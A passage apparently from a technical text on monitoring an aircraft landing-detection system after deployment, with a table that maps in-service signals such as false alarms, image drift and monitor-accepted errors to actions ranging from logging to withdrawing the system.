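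Missed errors need a much stricter threshold. The assurance case allows one per 10 million approaches, and the fleet makes about 219,000 approaches a year. If the claim were true, the chance of at least one missed error in the first year would be about 2%, so a single one is enough to suspend the system.

| Signal | Affected claim | Action |
|---|---|---|
| One rejected box, followed by normal images | None by itself | Log the images, scores and software version |
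| 30 or more unnecessary go-arounds in a month | False alarms are rare enough | Investigate the causes, and retest before changing any threshold |
| Brightness or noise drifts away from the test images | The test images represent real landings | Inspect the cameras, label a sample of new images and measure the error rates again |
| Repeated detector errors at one airport, all rejected | The detector errs on at most 1 approach in 1,000 | Stop using the system at that airport |
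| An unapproved software version, or a response slower than 0.5 seconds | The aircraft carries the tested system, and it is fast enough | Switch the system off on that aircraft |
| One dangerous error that the monitors accepted | The monitors miss at most 1 error in 10,000 | Suspend the system on all aircraft and investigate |
| One camera fault that misled both detector and monitors | No single fault defeats both | Withdraw the system from service until the team has redesigned it |

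Some of these events may also trigger a legal duty to report. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, so that a system doesn't repeatedly switch on and off. This rule suits the slow signals near the top of the table but not a missed error, because waiting for a second one would mean accepting another dangerous approach.

The most serious signals are errors that the monitor accepted, and these are also the hardest to detect because they look like normal approaches in its log. Finding them takes an independent measurement, such as radio guidance. At airports without one, people can check a random sample of accepted boxes, but no practical sample would be large enough to support a claim of 1 in 10 million. The team might therefore limit the first years of service to airports that have an independent measurement.
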